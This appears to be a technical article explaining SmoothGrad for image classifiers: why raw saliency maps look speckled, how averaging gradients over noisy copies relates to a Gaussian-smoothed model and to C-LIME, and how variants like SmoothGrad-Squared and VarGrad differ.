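# SmoothGrad: Averaging Gradients over Noisy Copies of an Input

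## Why gradient maps look noisy, and how SmoothGrad averages them

SmoothGrad shows which parts of an input, usually an image, a neural network's prediction is sensitive to. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes how strongly each pixel affects the prediction for each copy, and averages the results into one picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google proposed it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to address a common complaint that maps of pixel sensitivity look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas where a person sees nothing of interest. The averaged picture is usually easier to read. It is harder to tell whether it also represents the network's behavior more accurately, and much of the later work on the method is about that question.

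### From class score to saliency map

An image classifier computes a class score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In most networks these scores start as logits, which can take any value, and a final function, softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The input gradient, or raw gradient, is the list of partial derivatives of one class's score with respect to each input feature, evaluated at one input. A color image has three features per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.

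Three features are enough to see what the numbers mean. Suppose a model's score for some class is

S(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃

The score 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃ has the input gradient (2, −1, 5). Raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, raising the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.01, and the third feature has the largest effect. The gradient is the same at every input because the score is a weighted sum. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this case, in which the size of a weight is a reasonable measure of importance. A deep network's score is a nonlinear function of the image, so the paper replaces it near the given image with a linear approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that approximation are the entries of the input gradient. A large entry marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a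 lot, but the gradient carries no information about the effect of a large change.

To get a picture, Simonyan and his co-authors took the absolute value of every entry in the gradient and kept the largest of the three color values at each pixel. The resulting saliency map takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. They expected the bright pixels to fall on the object, so they used the maps, along with a color-segmentation step, to locate objects. This gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. The winner had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on location labels and their network was not. So raw maps do hold information about where the object is, despite their speckle.

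### Two readings of the speckle

Newer networks still produce speckled maps. The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* says that raw saliency maps tend to be noisy. One possible explanation is that the map is accurate and the network bases its score on pixels scattered across the image. The other is that the derivative at a single input is a poor guide to a pixel's importance, because it fluctuates with changes to the image that are far too small to matter. A background pixel would then be bright only because its derivative happened to be high for that exact image.

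A second three-feature model shows why one gradient cannot settle this:

S(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 sin(500x₃)

At x₃ = 0, the rippled model's input gradient is (2, −1, 5), the same as for the weighted sum above, so the two saliency maps are identical. But the third feature can never move the rippled model's score by more than 0.01 up or down. Its gradient entry is the largest because the ripple's slope there is its height times its frequency, 0.01 × 500. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) has a theorem to the effect that taking a gradient amplifies whatever in the function varies fastest. The gradients at nearby points distinguish the two models. If x₃ shifts by about 0.006, the rippled model's third entry goes from 5 to −5, while the weighted sum's stays at 5.

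Smilkov and his co-authors did much the same with a real network. They took one image and one random perturbation, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved from the original to the perturbed image in small steps. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the path correctly. For one pixel, they plotted the derivatives with respect to its red, green and blue values. They divided each derivative by the largest entry in the whole gradient at that step, to show whether the changes were large relative to the rest of the gradient. All three values changed sharply along the path.

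The gradient is likely to change sharply between similar inputs because most image networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, and ordinary training does nothing to keep those jumps small.

The plot covers one pixel of one image in one direction, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. It shows that the derivative fluctuates, but the second reading also requires the fluctuations to be meaningless, and whether they are depends on what one wants from an explanation. Smilkov and colleagues called their account a conjecture and asked for further evidence for or against it.

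Saturation is a separate problem with gradients that often gets confused with noise. An important feature can saturate the score, so that the score levels off and a small change in the feature no longer moves it. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists saturation among the proposed causes of noisy maps. Saturation explains why pixels that matter stay dark, but it does little to explain why pixels that seem not to matter light up.

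### The formula and the procedure

If the gradient at a point fluctuates too fast to be useful, a local average should be steadier. The exact average over all nearby images is out of reach, since a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and there is no practical way to integrate over that many dimensions. SmoothGrad estimates it by sampling:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + g₁) + M(x + g₂) + … + M(x + gₙ)]

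M is the input gradient of the chosen class score, n is the sample count, and each g is a fresh array of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. (The quantity that this estimates is itself the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.)

For the toy models with σ = 0.1, the formula leaves the weighted sum's map unchanged at (2, −1, 5). The third entry of the rippled score's map averages to nearly zero. With 50 copies, that entry would still have a sampling error of about 0.5, which is small compared with the original 5 but not compared with the true value.

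In practice the steps are these.

1. Choose the class to explain, usually the predicted one, and the score to differentiate, either its logit or its probability.
2. Choose σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues settled, by eye, on a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and about 50 copies.
3. Draw an independent noise value for every color value of every pixel and add it to the image.
4. Run the noisy copy through the network and backpropagate from the chosen score to the input. Keep the class fixed, even if the noise has changed the prediction.
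5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are n gradients, then average them entry by entry with their signs.
6. Take absolute values and reduce the three color values at each pixel to one, for example by keeping the largest.
7. Cap the values at their 99th percentile, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and show them as brightness.

Taking absolute values gives the same brightness to pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it. Smilkov and colleagues found this clearer on ImageNet photographs, where a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. Without a cap at the 99th percentile, a few extreme pixels can set the brightness scale and leave the map almost entirely black.

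The choice in step 1 can change the map a good deal. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, showed that the derivative of a class's probability equals that probability times the difference between the derivative of the class's own logit and the probability-weighted average of the derivatives of all the logits. A pixel that raises every logit by the same amount will therefore be bright in a logit map and black in a probability map. Black is arguably correct, since the pixel doesn't favor any class. Two networks can even give identical probabilities around an input and have very different logit gradients.

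However, probability gradients shrink toward zero when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient is scaled by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. If the logit gradients are of similar size, a noisy copy with p = 0.5 therefore counts about 250 times as much in SmoothGrad's average as one with p = 0.999. The map for a confident prediction can then reflect mostly the copies that the noise has damaged.

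Researchers differ on which score to differentiate. Simonyan and his co-authors used logits, the raw class scores, when generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. The 2017 comparisons of two objects in one image also used logits, while *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applied SmoothGrad to the logarithm of the probability. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities but make an exception for methods whose gradients are prone to vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the choice between logits and probabilities considerably changed the scores of gradient-based methods, and that logits located the relevant region better. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as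 debated. The logit looks like the safer default for SmoothGrad, given the weighting problem. Anyone publishing a map should state which score they differentiated so that others can reproduce it.

### The original comparisons

Smilkov and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They judged the maps on two qualities.

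Visual coherence meant that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The researchers inspected a random sample of 200 images to compare SmoothGrad with the raw gradient and two established methods. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank or neutral input to the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the backward pass. They found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps when it worked, but it was prone to fail, especially on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images, and the researchers could not explain why. They suggested that noise may affect different textures differently, so the improvement might have a different cause from the one they proposed.

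They also tested discriminativity, the ability to tell two objects apart. For a photograph containing, for example, a cat and a dog, they computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and colored the difference from blue to red. A good method should put one color on the cat and the other on the dog. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects better than the other methods, and Guided Backpropagation seemed the weakest. This comparison is more demanding because a method that simply traced the outlines in the photograph would give the same map for both classes and a difference of zero.

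The SmoothGrad paper does not test the maps quantitatively, because there was no ground truth to score them against and the researchers considered quantitative evaluation an unsolved problem. They also left open whether the noise in raw maps reflects how the network classifies. The experiments, including some with noise added during training, support the claim that averaging produces maps people find more coherent, but any further claims need evidence from later work.

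### Clear maps and faithful maps

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model uses, as opposed to what looks sensible to a person. Visual clarity is how easily a person can make sense of the map. A map can have one without the other. A careful hand-drawn outline of a gazelle would be clear but contain no information about the network. The raw gradient gives the network's exact sensitivity at one point, but it is often nearly unreadable. Smilkov and his colleagues noted a small example of this mismatch in methods that multiply the map by the image before displaying it. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can then show up as an edge in the displayed picture when the underlying map has none.

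Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct importance scores for a real network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that every feature needs a score but only one prediction constrains them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Every method narrows these down with its own assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of them. SmoothGrad assumes that variation on a scale finer than σ does not belong in the explanation.

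Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the top left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were still bright there. Kim and colleagues concluded that raw maps can be untruthful, though they added that this need not be true of all the noise. However, a pixel that is useless for the task can still affect the score if the network has not learned to ignore it, and in that case the bright patch is accurate. Their own explanation of the noise, that networks let irrelevant features through instead of filtering them out, rather supports this objection.

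In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) gave better evidence for discarding the fine detail. They traced much of it to max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small window of the image. On the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, which produces a checkerboard pattern. A ResNet50, a standard image network, showed the same excess of fine detail before any training, so at least part of the speckle does not come from what the network has learned. They then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and found that the remainder predicted the network's output for slightly altered images almost as well as the full gradient did.

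Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue instead that fine detail in the gradient shows that the network really relies on fine detail in the image, and that a smoothed map explains a smoother substitute for the network. On a convolutional network trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their measure of how fine-grained a map is fell from 0.390 for the raw gradient to 0.286 for SmoothGrad. They count the difference, 0.104, as the loss of faithfulness. By this definition the raw gradient is perfectly faithful, and any method that smooths it loses exactly as much faithfulness as it gains in simplicity, so the trade-off they report follows partly from the definition.

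A comparison in the same study avoids this problem. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same architecture with a smoothed version of ReLU. Its raw gradient measured 0.202, well below what SmoothGrad had achieved on the ordinary network, and applying SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.196. The speckle is therefore a property of the function the network computes, and some networks have much less of it, which counts against calling it an error in the map. This is still compatible with the rippled toy model, where the ripple was real but hardly affected the score.

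Researchers still use SmoothGrad, although the cause of the noise is unresolved. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied which on-screen objects matter to game-playing agents as they learn, and repeated their main results with SmoothGrad and other methods as a check. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used SmoothGrad to clean up maps showing which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction. They used 50 copies and 10% noise, following the 2017 SmoothGrad paper. They write that it is still uncertain whether the noise they average away reflects real features of the model or comes from the limits of the attribution method.

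## What the average computes: the gradient of a smoothed model

With enough noisy copies, a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed model at the clean image. The smoothed model's score for any image is the original model's average score over noisy versions of that image. This identity depends on a condition that several published statements of it leave out.

### The smoothed model

Write f for the class score that the user has chosen to differentiate, ε for one array of the Gaussian noise, and E for the average over all such noise. The smoothed model is

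f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

The smoothed model f_σ's score for a photograph is the average of the network f's scores over infinitely many noisy copies of it. If f is a weighted sum of the features, f_σ equals f because the noise averages to zero, but the two differ where f curves.

The function f_σ is a Gaussian blur of the score, treated as a function of 150,528 pixel values. Blurring the photograph applies the same mathematics to brightness as a function of two coordinates, which mixes neighboring pixels. The definition of f_σ does not depend on which pixels are neighbors.

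The gradient of f_σ follows in two steps. For one fixed noise array, moving x a little moves x + ε by the same amount, so the gradient of f(x + ε) with respect to x is ∇f(x + ε). Averaging over the noise then gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. The second step swaps the order of averaging and differentiating, which is valid if f is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L the score never changes by more than L times the distance moved. The ratios that define the derivative are then at most L in size for every noise array, so the swap follows from the dominated convergence theorem. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that f is Lipschitz within every bounded region and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial.

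Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling meet the stronger condition. They are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces, so L can be the slope of the steepest piece. The gradient does not exist where pieces with different slopes meet, but these boundaries have zero volume, so a noisy copy lands on one with probability zero.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state as a proposition that a SmoothGrad map is the saliency map of a different model. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive this identity from the theory of mollification, which smooths a rough function by averaging it against a bump-shaped one. They also prove that the average over n copies is an unbiased estimate of ∇f_σ and converges to it as n grows. This limit depends on the noise distribution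 and not on n, so bringing the map closer to the raw gradient requires a smaller σ rather than more copies.

The identity holds for the average of gradients with their signs kept. Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values before averaging gives a result that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. A logit map and a probability map also correspond to different smoothed models, because averaging probabilities over the noise is different from averaging logits and then applying softmax.

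### The same gradient from scores alone

There is a second formula for ∇f_σ, which uses no gradients of f. Write the average as an integral over all images u, where p_σ is the Gaussian density:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(u) p_σ(u − x) du

Here x appears only inside the density, so only the density needs differentiating. Its gradient with respect to x is (u − x)/σ² times the density itself. Writing ε for u − x again gives

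∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

Each noise array is weighted by the score it produced. If copies in which the noise brightens a pixel tend to score higher, that pixel gets a positive entry. Since this formula does not differentiate f, f can have jumps, as long as it does not grow too fast. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, the two formulas agree: E[ε f(x + ε)] = σ² E[∇f(x + ε)]. The lemma requires the same continuity condition as before.

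Robotics researchers treat the two formulas as rival estimators. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares them for training robot controllers in simulators whose physics a computer can differentiate. In the gradient-free version, the paper subtracts the noise-free result from each noisy one. This doesn't change the expected value, because ε averages to zero, and it usually reduces the sampling error.

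Even with that correction, the gradient-free version is impractical for images. Suppose the score is a plain sum of d features, each with weight a. Every sampled gradient is then exact, so one copy is enough. In the gradient-free version, random changes in all the other features add error to the estimate of each entry, and the standard deviation of an entry from one copy is a√(d + 1). For 150,528 features, that is about 388 times the entry itself. Averaging would need about 150,000 copies to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the entry.

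### The best-fitting plane

The gradient-free formula connects SmoothGrad to a family of methods that seem to work quite differently. LIME, a widely used explanation method, perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define a version for continuous features, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. They show that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected output if they use the same noise:

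SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here a is a noisy copy of x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the score. SmoothGrad's usual noise has variance σ² in every feature and is uncorrelated across features, so the entry for each feature is that feature's covariance with the score, divided by σ².

The proof for C-LIME is the usual derivation of linear regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimize E[(w·a + b − f(a))²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this into the condition for w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)). For SmoothGrad, the formula again follows from Stein's lemma, because cov(a, f(a)) equals E[ε f(x + ε)].

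The entries of a SmoothGrad map are therefore the slopes of the plane that best predicts the model's score across the noisy copies. The map describes the effect of changes about as large as the noise, whereas the raw gradient describes the effect of vanishingly small ones.

The best plane can still fit badly, and the map contains no sign of it. Take a score of x² at x = 0. Any change to the feature raises the score, but the slopes on either side cancel, the best-fitting line is flat, and the feature gets an entry of zero at every σ. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* gives the general rule. Noise that is symmetric around the input picks up only the odd part of the function there, the part that changes sign when the perturbation does. (Squaring the gradients before averaging avoids the cancellation.)

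Agarwal and colleagues checked the agreement on small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets: simulated points with 2 features, Polish company bankruptcies with 15, and online shopping sessions with 11. With σ = 1, the average distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and the two were practically equivalent at about 100 perturbations. On the bankruptcy data, they agreed after fewer perturbations when there was less noise, and after more when the network was 86% accurate rather than 96%.

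These results don't carry over to photographs. Ordinary least squares needs more samples than features to have a unique solution, so C-LIME would need over 150,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 color image to produce a unique map. In the same paper's theoretical bounds, the number of samples sufficient for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features, while the number sufficient for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

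The theorem also does not cover standard LIME, which discretizes the features, weights the samples by their distance from the input and favors explanations with few features. Another common modification adds a squared penalty of strength λ on the linear model's weights, which changes the formula to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). With equal noise in every feature, this shrinks all the entries by the same factor, σ²/(σ² + λ), so the map looks the same once rescaled for display.

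### A kink, a ripple and a step

One-feature functions are enough to see when smoothing adds information, when it removes some, and when the identity fails.

The first is ReLU itself, f(x) = max(0, x). Its gradient is 0 below zero and 1 above. The average gradient over noisy copies is the probability that a copy lands above zero:

∇f_σ(x) = Φ(x/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At x = −0.1 the raw gradient is 0. With σ = 0.1 the smoothed gradient is Φ(−1), or about 0.16, because about 16% of the copies cross the kink. The smoothed model's score is also slightly different, at 0.008 where the original's is 0. The raw gradient contains no hint that the unit would switch on if the input rose by 0.1, and the smoothed one does.

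With 50 copies, about eight would cross, and the standard error is 0.05. The gradient-free formula has the same expected value but a standard error of 0.09. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022), a robotics paper, works through the same function and also finds that both estimates converge to the exact gradient and that the gradient-free one varies more.

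The second function is a straight line with the ripple from the earlier toy model added:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) has the gradient 1 + 5 cos(500x), which swings between −4 and 6. Gaussian averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2). For this ripple with σ = 0.01, the factor is exp(−12.5), about four in a million, so the smoothed gradient is within 0.00002 of 1 at every x. With σ = 0.001, the factor is 0.88 and the gradient still swings between −3.4 and 5.4. Smoothing removes the ripple only when σ is well above 1/500.

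*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* treats this damping and the gradient's amplification of fast ripples as two opposing filters. For SmoothGrad, their product, ω exp(−ω²σ²/2), peaks at frequency ω = 1/σ. A map made with σ = 0.01 therefore responds most to waves of frequency 100, and the choice of σ determines which scale of variation the map emphasizes.

The fitted line, with a slope of 1, leaves out the function's ripple. Whether the ripple is negligible depends on the size of the input changes one cares about. It accounts for a third of the variance in the score over noisy copies with σ = 0.01, but only about 0.5% with σ = 0.1.

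The ripple also reverses which of the two estimators is more accurate. Averaging 50 sampled gradients gives the error of about 0.5 noted earlier, while the gradient-free formula, with the noise-free score subtracted, gives about 0.2. Suh and colleagues report the same effect in stiff physical systems, where gradients are large and change abruptly. The gradient-free formula is still less accurate for images, where the number of features matters more than this effect.

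The third function is a hard step that scores 1 if x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The smoothed model is Φ(x/σ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. At x = 0 with σ = 0.1, its slope is about 4, and the gradient-free formula also gives 4. But the step is flat everywhere except at the jump, and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly there. Every sampled gradient is therefore 0, and SmoothGrad returns 0 however many copies it uses. The identity fails, and SmoothGrad no longer agrees with C-LIME, whose fitted line has the correct slope of 4. The variance of the sampled gradients is also zero, so it doesn't reveal the error.

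Some published conditions do not rule this case out. Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for functions whose derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite average. Sarpong and Commey require f to be locally integrable and its gradient to grow at most polynomially. A step function meets both conditions as literally stated, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at one point. Both conditions should also require a suitable kind of continuity, such as Lipschitz continuity. Suh and colleagues correctly allow jumps in their lemma for the gradient-free estimator but not in their lemma for averaged gradients.

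Ordinary image networks have no jumps in their output, but some other models do. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so SmoothGrad would produce a blank map for it. A network that rounds its inputs or internal values has the same problem if its gradients are computed exactly.

Continuity alone gives little protection in practice. If a steep ramp replaces the step, climbing from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the function is Lipschitz with L = 1,000 and the identity holds. With σ = 0.1 and the input at the middle of the ramp, a noisy copy has a 0.4% chance of landing on the slope. With 50 copies, there is about an 82% chance that none land there and SmoothGrad returns 0. If exactly one does, it returns 20. The long-run average is still 4, but hardly any single map would come near it. Suh and colleagues call it empirical bias when an estimator that is unbiased in theory looks biased,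 and deceptively consistent, at any practical number of samples. A ReLU network with very steep, narrow transitions could mislead a SmoothGrad user in the same way.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Smilkov and colleagues described SmoothGrad as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. But Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth" and instead adds higher-order derivatives to it.

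Their argument expands each sampled gradient in a Taylor series around the clean input and then averages over the noise. Odd powers of the noise average to zero and even powers don't. With one feature, and with M for the raw gradient, the result is

SmoothGrad(x) ≈ M(x) + (σ²/2) M″(x) + (σ⁴/8) M⁗(x) + …

plus a remainder. The general term is the derivative of order 2k multiplied by σ²ᵏ/(2ᵏ k!). Seo and colleagues looked for a term in this series that would smooth M, found none, and took this as evidence against the 2017 account.

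The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The coefficients are those of the exponential series, 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + ..., where t stands for the operation "differentiate twice and multiply by σ²/2". The exponential of that operation is Gaussian averaging. It is also the solution of the heat equation, which describes how a sharp pattern of temperatures evens out over time. With many features, the second derivative becomes the sum of the second derivatives over all of them, and the same result holds. So the series is the Taylor expansion of Gaussian smoothing, and the whole sum smooths the gradient even though no single term does.

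The rippled function is an example. With σ = 0.01, the series multiplies the ripple's contribution to the gradient by 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5 + …. The terms grow to about 30,000 before they shrink, and they cancel to leave exp(−12.5), the factor found above. Stopping the series early can therefore give a gradient that is far off. At x = 0, the raw gradient is 6 and the smoothed gradient is 1, but the raw gradient plus the first correction is −56.5.

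The theorem is still informative when σ is small compared with the scale on which the gradient varies. The first correction then dominates, so SmoothGrad differs from the raw gradient by an amount that depends on how the gradient curves around the input. Seo and colleagues are right that the map contains information that the raw gradient at x lacks. They are also literally right that the score function's own gradient stays as jagged as before, because SmoothGrad smooths the map without changing the network.

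However, the series approximates SmoothGrad poorly for ReLU networks. The theorem assumes that the score has several continuous derivatives, but a ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear. Within each piece, all derivatives beyond the first are zero, so the series reduces to the raw gradient. For the single ReLU at x = −0.1, it gives 0, while the correct value is 0.16. The smoothing comes entirely from noisy copies that land in other pieces, whose gradients can't be determined from the derivatives at x.

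Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and they appeal to theorems on how well networks can approximate smooth functions. But two functions can be close in value and still have very different slopes. The rippled function stays within 0.01 of x, yet its gradient is off by as much as 5. Seo and colleagues also conjecture that higher-order derivatives are connected with sensible explanations. They could not test this directly because computing the series for a real image is intractable. The ReLU case gives a reason to doubt the conjecture.

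### Which function does the user want explained?

With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map accurately describes the smoothed model f_σ, but the network that makes the decisions is f. How much this difference matters depends on what the user wants to know.

Mehrpanah and colleagues, who favor explaining the deployed model, object that nobody knows the properties of the smoothed surrogate, including how well it classifies. They define an "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of the original and the surrogate, summed over the training data. They also warn that models that behave differently can have the same explanation. For example, the rippled function and f(x) = x have indistinguishable maps at σ = 0.01.

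That warning also applies to raw gradients, as the two three-feature models with identical saliency maps showed. Functions with very different gradients can also behave similarly. For the rippled function with σ = 0.01, the squared distance between the gradients of f and f_σ averages 12.5, but their scores never differ by more than about 0.01.

A stronger reason to worry about the surrogate is that the noisy copies are not very close to the image. With d = 150,528 features, almost every copy's distance from the original is within 1% of σ√d. At a noise level of 15%, that distance is about 58 times the full range of a pixel, and the average includes practically nothing closer. If the network responds differently to noisy photographs than to clean ones, the map reflects its response to the noisy ones.

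The raw gradient is also the right tool for some purposes. Someone looking for the tiny input change that moves a score fastest, such as an attacker, needs the small-scale fluctuations that smoothing removes, and a smoothed map would mislead them.

The argument for the smoothed model is that most questions about a prediction concern changes large enough to notice. Someone who asks which parts of a photograph mattered is thinking of visible differences, and the slope at a single point can be almost irrelevant to those, as it is for the rippled function. The best-fitting plane over changes of a stated size is closer to what they asked for. But photographs don't usually differ from one another by independent noise in every pixel, so the plane fits the model's behavior on images it may rarely be given in use.

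Users can partly check whether the smoothed model matches the original with almost no extra computation. SmoothGrad already runs every noisy copy through the network, and the average of those scores estimates f_σ(x). If the average is close to f(x), the two models give similar scores, at least for this image. If it favors a different class, the map describes a model that would have classified the image differently, and a smaller σ is worth trying. In systems that use randomized smoothing and classify by the network's average output under Gaussian noise, the smoothed model is the deployed model, so there is no mismatch.

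## Combining the samples: mean, absolute value, square or variance

SmoothGrad computes one gradient for each noisy copy and averages the gradients, keeping their signs. Some researchers and several software libraries combine the same gradients differently, sometimes still calling the method SmoothGrad. How the gradients are combined can move a feature from the top of the importance ranking to the bottom.

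### Five ways to combine the same gradients

For one feature, such as the red value of one pixel, let G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ be its entries in the n sampled gradients. Five summaries of these numbers are in use.

1. The signed mean is m = (1/n) × (G₁ + … + Gₙ). This is SmoothGrad.
2. The absolute value of the mean is |m|, which is what a SmoothGrad picture usually shows.
3. The mean of absolute values is (1/n) × (|G₁| + … + |Gₙ|).
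4. SmoothGrad-Squared is the mean square, (1/n) × (G₁² + … + Gₙ²).
5. VarGrad is the variance, (1/n) × ((G₁ − m)² + … + (Gₙ − m)²).

Suppose four noisy copies give one feature the gradients 3, −1, 3 and −1, and give another feature a gradient of 2 every time. The signed means are 1 and 2, so SmoothGrad ranks the steady feature higher. The mean absolute value is 2 for both. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 5 and 4, and VarGrad gives 4 and 0, so both rank the fluctuating feature higher.

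*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) introduced VarGrad as "a variance analog to SmoothGrad". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines it formally for any base method, not just the raw gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared has no paper of its own, and *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described it as an unpublished variant that the open-source SmoothGrad code computed by default. Interest in both variants comes largely from that study's pixel-removal test, ROAR, in which they did far better than SmoothGrad.

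SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are in squared units, so doubling the score quadruples them. Taking square roots restores the units of a gradient and leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged, but it changes how the map looks. Squaring turns a 3-to-1 brightness ratio into 9-to-1, so a squared map can look much cleaner than an unsquared one that ranks the pixels identically.

Squaring also gives more weight to the copies with the largest gradients. In a probability map, a copy with p = 0.5 has 250 times the weight of one with p = 0.999 before squaring, and more than 60,000 times after. There is therefore more reason to use logits when squaring than when taking the plain average.

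### When SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad agree

Expanding the square in VarGrad's definition gives (Gₖ − m)² = Gₖ² − 2mGₖ + m². The Gₖ average to m, so averaging this expression over the copies gives the mean square minus 2m² plus m². Rearranged, this is

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

The identity is exact for every feature and any number of copies, so the two variants are nearly equal when the squared mean is small compared with the variance. For example, if a feature's gradients have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, SmoothGrad-Squared is 26 and VarGrad is 25. The two also rank features identically if the squared mean is the same fraction of the variance for every feature.

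Hooker and colleagues used this to explain why the variants behaved so similarly in their tests. They observed that for many images the mean gradient seemed much smaller than the mean squared gradient. That comparison depends on the units, since multiplying the score by 10 multiplies a gradient by 10 and its square by 100. The right comparison is between the square of the mean and the mean square. It takes almost no extra computation, because a program can compute all three maps from a running sum of the gradients and another of their squares.

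With n copies, the square of the sampled mean is, on average, the true squared mean plus 1/n of the true variance. Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies, so a feature whose gradients truly average to zero would still have a squared sampled mean of about a fifteenth of its variance, on average. A SmoothGrad picture made from few copies therefore partly reflects the variance, though faintly and with noise.

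### Why only the signed mean is the gradient of a smoothed model

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the smoothed model f_σ because averaging and differentiating can be done in either order. This argument doesn't apply if the gradients are squared or replaced by their absolute values before averaging.

This shows that the other summaries differ from the gradient of f_σ, but they might still be the gradient of some other function. With several features, we can test for that. In the gradient of any smooth function, entry 1 changes with x₂ at the same rate that entry 2 changes with x₁, because both rates are the same second derivative.

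The score x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁). The signed mean is also (x₂, x₁), so its first entry changes with x₂ at the same rate as its second changes with x₁, which is 1. For SmoothGrad-Squared, which is (x₂² + σ², x₁² + σ²), these rates are 2x₂ and 2x₁, which differ unless the two features are equal. The rates for the mean of absolute values also differ unless the features are equal. VarGrad is (σ², σ²), so both of its rates are 0, but for the score x₁²x₂ they are 8σ²x₂ and 8σ²x₁, which are generally different.

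The absolute value of the mean also fails the test wherever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, but this hardly matters because taking the absolute value discards only the signs of a true gradient. The entries are still the sizes of the smoothed model's sensitivities. The mean of absolute values, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad all include some of the fluctuation that averaging the signed gradients would cancel.

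### Simple functions with known answers

The table gives the long-run values for one-feature functions with σ = 0.1. The absolute value of the mean has no column because none of these means is negative.

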